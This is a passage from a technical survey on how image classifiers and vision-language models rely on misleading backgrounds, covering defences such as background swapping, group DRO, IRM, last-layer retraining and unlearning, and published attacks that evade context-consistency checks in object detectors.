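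The marks don't have to be precise, but missing part of the bird does more harm than including some background. Accuracy barely fell when people marked every square that the bird touched, but fell sharply when they marked only squares that the bird filled completely, probably because parts of the bird stayed in the background. The quality of the filled-in scenery mattered less. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only a few points.

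AutoBackSwap helps more on some datasets than on others. On the easiest version of Spawrious, the set of dog breeds in different scenery, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as the 89.1% from ordinary training. On the hardest version it was 64.3%, up from 51.3%. AutoBackSwap also doesn't check whether an object makes sense in its new place, so a car may end up in the sky.

Two other methods don't need object locations, but their gains are smaller. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* changes each training picture until a classifier gives it a randomly chosen label, then trains a new network on the changed pictures with those labels. Because the labels are random, neither the original object nor its background predicts them, so the new network has to learn from the changes, which the method makes more like real examples of the chosen class. On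 Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.1%, while average accuracy fell by one percentage point.

Gowda and colleagues used a language model during training. In one version, they encouraged the network to treat two classes as similar if their written descriptions were similar. In another, they passed the image features through a fixed part of a language model. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% in the first version and 20.2% in the second, so the networks still got about four out of five of these pictures wrong.

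### Training for the worst group

Engineers can also keep the pictures as they are and change the objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO sorts the pictures by label and background and minimises the loss of the group on which the network does worst:

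min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = −(1/n_g) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The sum covers the n_g pictures in group g. To see what difference this makes, compare two hypothetical classifiers on groups of the same sizes as in the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy of classifier A | Accuracy of classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 94% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 97% | 93% |
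| Landbirds on water | 184 | 75% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 55% | 91% |
| Average over all pictures | 4,795 | 97.1% | 93.7% |

If we use the error rate as the loss, ordinary training selects A because its average error is 2.9%, against 6.3% for B. Group DRO selects B because it compares their worst-group errors, which are 45% for A and 9% for B.

Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with a high loss during training. Like simple reweighting, it stops working once a large network has memorised the rare pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with either a stronger penalty on large parameters or early stopping.

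Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues devised Coloured MNIST, only requires knowing which environment each picture came from, such as which camera took it. In its practical form, it minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ stands for the network's scores, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore favours cues that justify the same confidence in every environment.

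In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so its ideal log-odds are ln 4 = 1.4 in the first and ln 9 = 2.2 in the second. IRM penalises a network that uses only colour because the network can't match both values. Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its ideal log-odds are 1.1 in both and a network that uses only shape incurs no penalty. With IRM, accuracy in the test environment rose from 17.1% to 66.9%. But if colour had been equally reliable in both training environments, IRM wouldn't have penalised it either.

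Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods of this kind with ordinary training under equal conditions and found that the methods often did no better. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings. For example, a method with an adjustable penalty has an advantage if its developers tune it on pictures that resemble the test pictures.

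The published results for group DRO on Waterbirds may show the same effect. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO, against 74.9% for ordinary training. In the comparison with AutoBackSwap, group DRO reached only 82.2%. A plausible reason for the difference is that the methods listed in the 2022 paper used validation pictures with group labels to choose their settings, while the later comparison decided when to stop training by average accuracy alone. Other details of the training could also have contributed.

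### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network calculates each label's score as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the picture. If the features describe both the bird and the water, the only reason a classifier relies on the water may be that its last layer gives the water features too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network in the ordinary way, then replacing its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. They left the other layers unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the published result for group DRO. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

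The new last layer could work only if the network had already learned to recognise the birds. To check this more directly, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how many birds appeared on their usual background, then tested them on images with and without scenery.

| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on plain grey |
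|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the unusual background recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which was right 95.5% of the time. The researchers also found that a network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its separate scores for the bird and the background. The log-odds formula combines evidence in the same way, so the background seems to outweigh the bird without preventing the network from recognising it.

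The networks had some help from earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, but the team reports similar results on other datasets without this advantage.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks learned nothing usable about cars and trucks when a digit in the same picture revealed the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the result depends on how often the digit matches the label. When it matched in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could distinguish the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, but it could not when the digit always matched. Occasional exceptions therefore seem to be enough for a network to learn the harder cue, even if its original last layer makes little use of it.

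Retraining a network's last layer can change its decisions only as far as its existing features allow. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to study texture. The share of answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% for a network trained entirely on repainted pictures. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

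### When every training picture follows the pattern

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both depend on pictures that break the usual link between object and background. The AutoBackSwap researchers measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without the 240 exceptions in the training set:

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
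| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | about 92% |

When the training pictures included no exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, two of the defences did worse than no defence. Group DRO had only two groups left, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and a classifier that uses only the scenery can do well on both. Last-layer retraining has the same problem. The network probably still has good bird features, as in the experiment with grey backgrounds, but nothing in the remaining pictures shows that those features should get more weight than the water.

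The gap was even larger on a new set of generated pictures with four kinds of vehicle in four settings. AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training, 9.2% for last-layer retraining and 4.8% for group DRO. The AutoBackSwap researchers designed this dataset themselves, and its difficulty comes from the backgrounds, which their method is meant to handle.

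### Repairing vision-language models

Retraining a large vision-language model on swapped backgrounds would be expensive, so researchers look for smaller fixes. The simplest is to tell the model to ignore the background. Qwen3-VL reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds with this instruction and performed significantly worse without it.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough repair called PURGE. In its simplest version, the researchers split each picture into one that shows only the object and one that shows only the background. They then train a small part of the model to keep saying that the object is present in the first picture, while lowering the probability that it says so for the second:

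loss = −E[log P(yes | object only)] + λ · E[log P(yes | background only)]

The model can lower the second term without limit by making "yes" less and less likely, which could damage its other abilities, so the researchers also tried variants that keep the model close to its original answers. They report fewer detections of absent objects and fewer errors caused by misleading scenery in several models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, with little or no loss of general performance in most tests.

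This version of PURGE targets models that detect a sheep in an empty pasture. It is less clear whether it helps a model detect a real sheep in an office, where the surroundings make a sheep unlikely. Another version also trains on objects that the model has missed.

### What a classifier loses without context

Discarding the background lowers accuracy only when the object itself is hard to recognise. In the cow and camel example, ignoring the ground lowers accuracy on ordinary blurred pictures from 95% to 83%. It doesn't lower accuracy on sharp pictures, because the animal is stronger evidence than the ground whenever the two point to different labels. Camera-trap pictures of animals at night are more like the blurred pictures, and most ImageNet pictures are more like the sharp ones.

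Whether the loss of average accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often the background is misleading. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowers average accuracy by 3.9 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 18. If a share f of the pictures comes from the worst group and the rest follow the usual mix, the original network is right on (98.1 − 23.2f)% of pictures and the retrained one on (94.2 − 1.3f)%. The retrained network is more accurate if f exceeds about 18%. That is a high share for accidental changes of scene, but someone choosing the scenes on purpose could make every picture a worst-group case.

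The defences also need extra information. Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture, last-layer retraining needs such labels for a small set, and AutoBackSwap needs object locations for a few hundred pictures. Engineers also have to know which cue to remove. A classifier can still rely on a misleading tint on the object after backgrounds are swapped, or on a tree that often appears next to landbirds after land and water are balanced.

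Removing one cue can also make a classifier rely more on another, as Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Gradient starvation may be the reason, since removing a strong cue lets the classifier learn weaker ones, whether they belong to the object or are other shortcuts.

Something similar may have happened in the AutoBackSwap comparison. The researchers trained one network with strong random colour changes and blends of different pictures, two techniques engineers often use to make classifiers more reliable. On Waterbirds without exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. The researchers suspect that these techniques made the network rely more on the background, but they did not test this.

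### Checking whether an object fits its scene

Engineers can also keep the context and use it to detect attacks. If an adversary alters a stop sign so that a detector labels it a speed limit sign, the new label may not fit with the pedestrian crossing beside the sign. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a check for such mismatches for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of a picture and then labels each one.

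Their system gives each region a context profile, which describes the region's own features and how information from the other regions and the whole scene changes them. For each label, they trained an autoencoder on profiles from ordinary pictures. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, which it does badly when the input is unlike its training data. When the detector labels a region "speed limit", the system passes the region's profile to the speed-limit autoencoder and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too high.

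In most of their tests, Li and colleagues achieved an AUROC above 0.95, meaning that an altered region had a more than 95% chance of getting a higher error than an unaltered one. The adversary in these tests knew the detector's parameters and training data but altered only one object or patch of background and did not try to fool the check.

The check is better suited to detecting attacks on the object than attacks through the background. When a flower makes a classifier label a dog "insect", the wrong label fits the scene, so the surroundings don't trigger an alarm. However, the profile also contains the object's own features, which might still show that it doesn't look like an insect. The check could also raise a false alarm when the detector correctly labels a cow on a beach, because the scene is real but unusual.

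### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

An adversary can evade such a check by making the rest of the scene agree with the false label. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) used small perturbations to change the labels of several objects at once. To make a detector label a bird as a table, for example, they also made it label a second bird as a chair and report another chair that wasn't there. They calculated the perturbations on two known detectors and tested them on six others, trying up to six versions per picture.

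When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 20 steps out of 255, its average success rate against the six unknown detectors on one set of pictures was 29% if it changed only the target object and 46% if it also changed the other objects consistently. Giving the other objects random labels raised the rate to 40%, so most of the gain did not come from making the scene plausible, and some may have come from having several attempts. These detectors also had no explicit consistency check.

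In a second paper, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), Cai, Rane and colleagues attacked detectors that use a simple check. The check accepts a list of labels only if every pair of them has appeared together in at least one training picture. The attack starts with the intended false label and finds compatible labels for the other objects. Among those, it picks the ones that were easiest to produce in earlier trials. The adversary then submits a single altered picture without first testing it on the target. An attack counts as successful only if the detector gives the false label and the list passes the check.

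| Largest change per pixel value | Attack | Known detector | Three unknown detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 255 | Labels chosen at random | 30.4% | 14–18% |
| 10 of 255 | Compatible labels | 70.6% | 23–28% |
| 50 of 255 | Labels chosen at random | 34.0% | 25–30% |
| 50 of 255 | Compatible labels | 92.6% | 51–62% |

Choosing compatible labels made a large difference, though the highest success rates required changes that people could see. The check was also basic, since it ignored objects' size and position. Cai and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew which objects appear together in the defender's data, but a real adversary would have to estimate this.

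Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested the more sophisticated check with autoencoders against an adversary who knew how it worked. The attack has three steps:

1. It perturbs the picture until the detector gives the target object the false label.
2. It calculates how the context profiles would have to change for the autoencoders to reconstruct them well.
3. It perturbs the picture further until it produces both the false label and the new profiles.

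In most cases, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. An AUROC of 0.95 against an adversary who ignores the check is therefore weak evidence of how well the check performs against one who targets it. Yin and colleagues also considered an adversary who knows the check's design but not its parameters, and trains a copy to practise on.

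### Defences against an adversary who chooses the background

Of the defences in this section, only these consistency checks have results against an adversary who targets the defence itself. The results for swapped backgrounds, group DRO, IRM, last-layer retraining, counterfactuals, language guidance and unlearning show how well each method handles accidental shifts, on test pictures that nobody chose to fool the defended model. Xiao and colleagues did search for misleading backgrounds, but they used networks trained in the ordinary way.

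Worst-group accuracy is an average over the backgrounds within a group, so it does not measure the worst case. An adversary who can try many backgrounds may therefore cause errors far more often than one would expect from this figure.

Hosseini and Poovendran found that training with random colour shifts only partly protected classifiers against shifts chosen to mislead them, and Zhong and colleagues found the same for shadows. The equivalent test for backgrounds would be to train a network on images with swapped backgrounds, then search again for the background that misleads it most.
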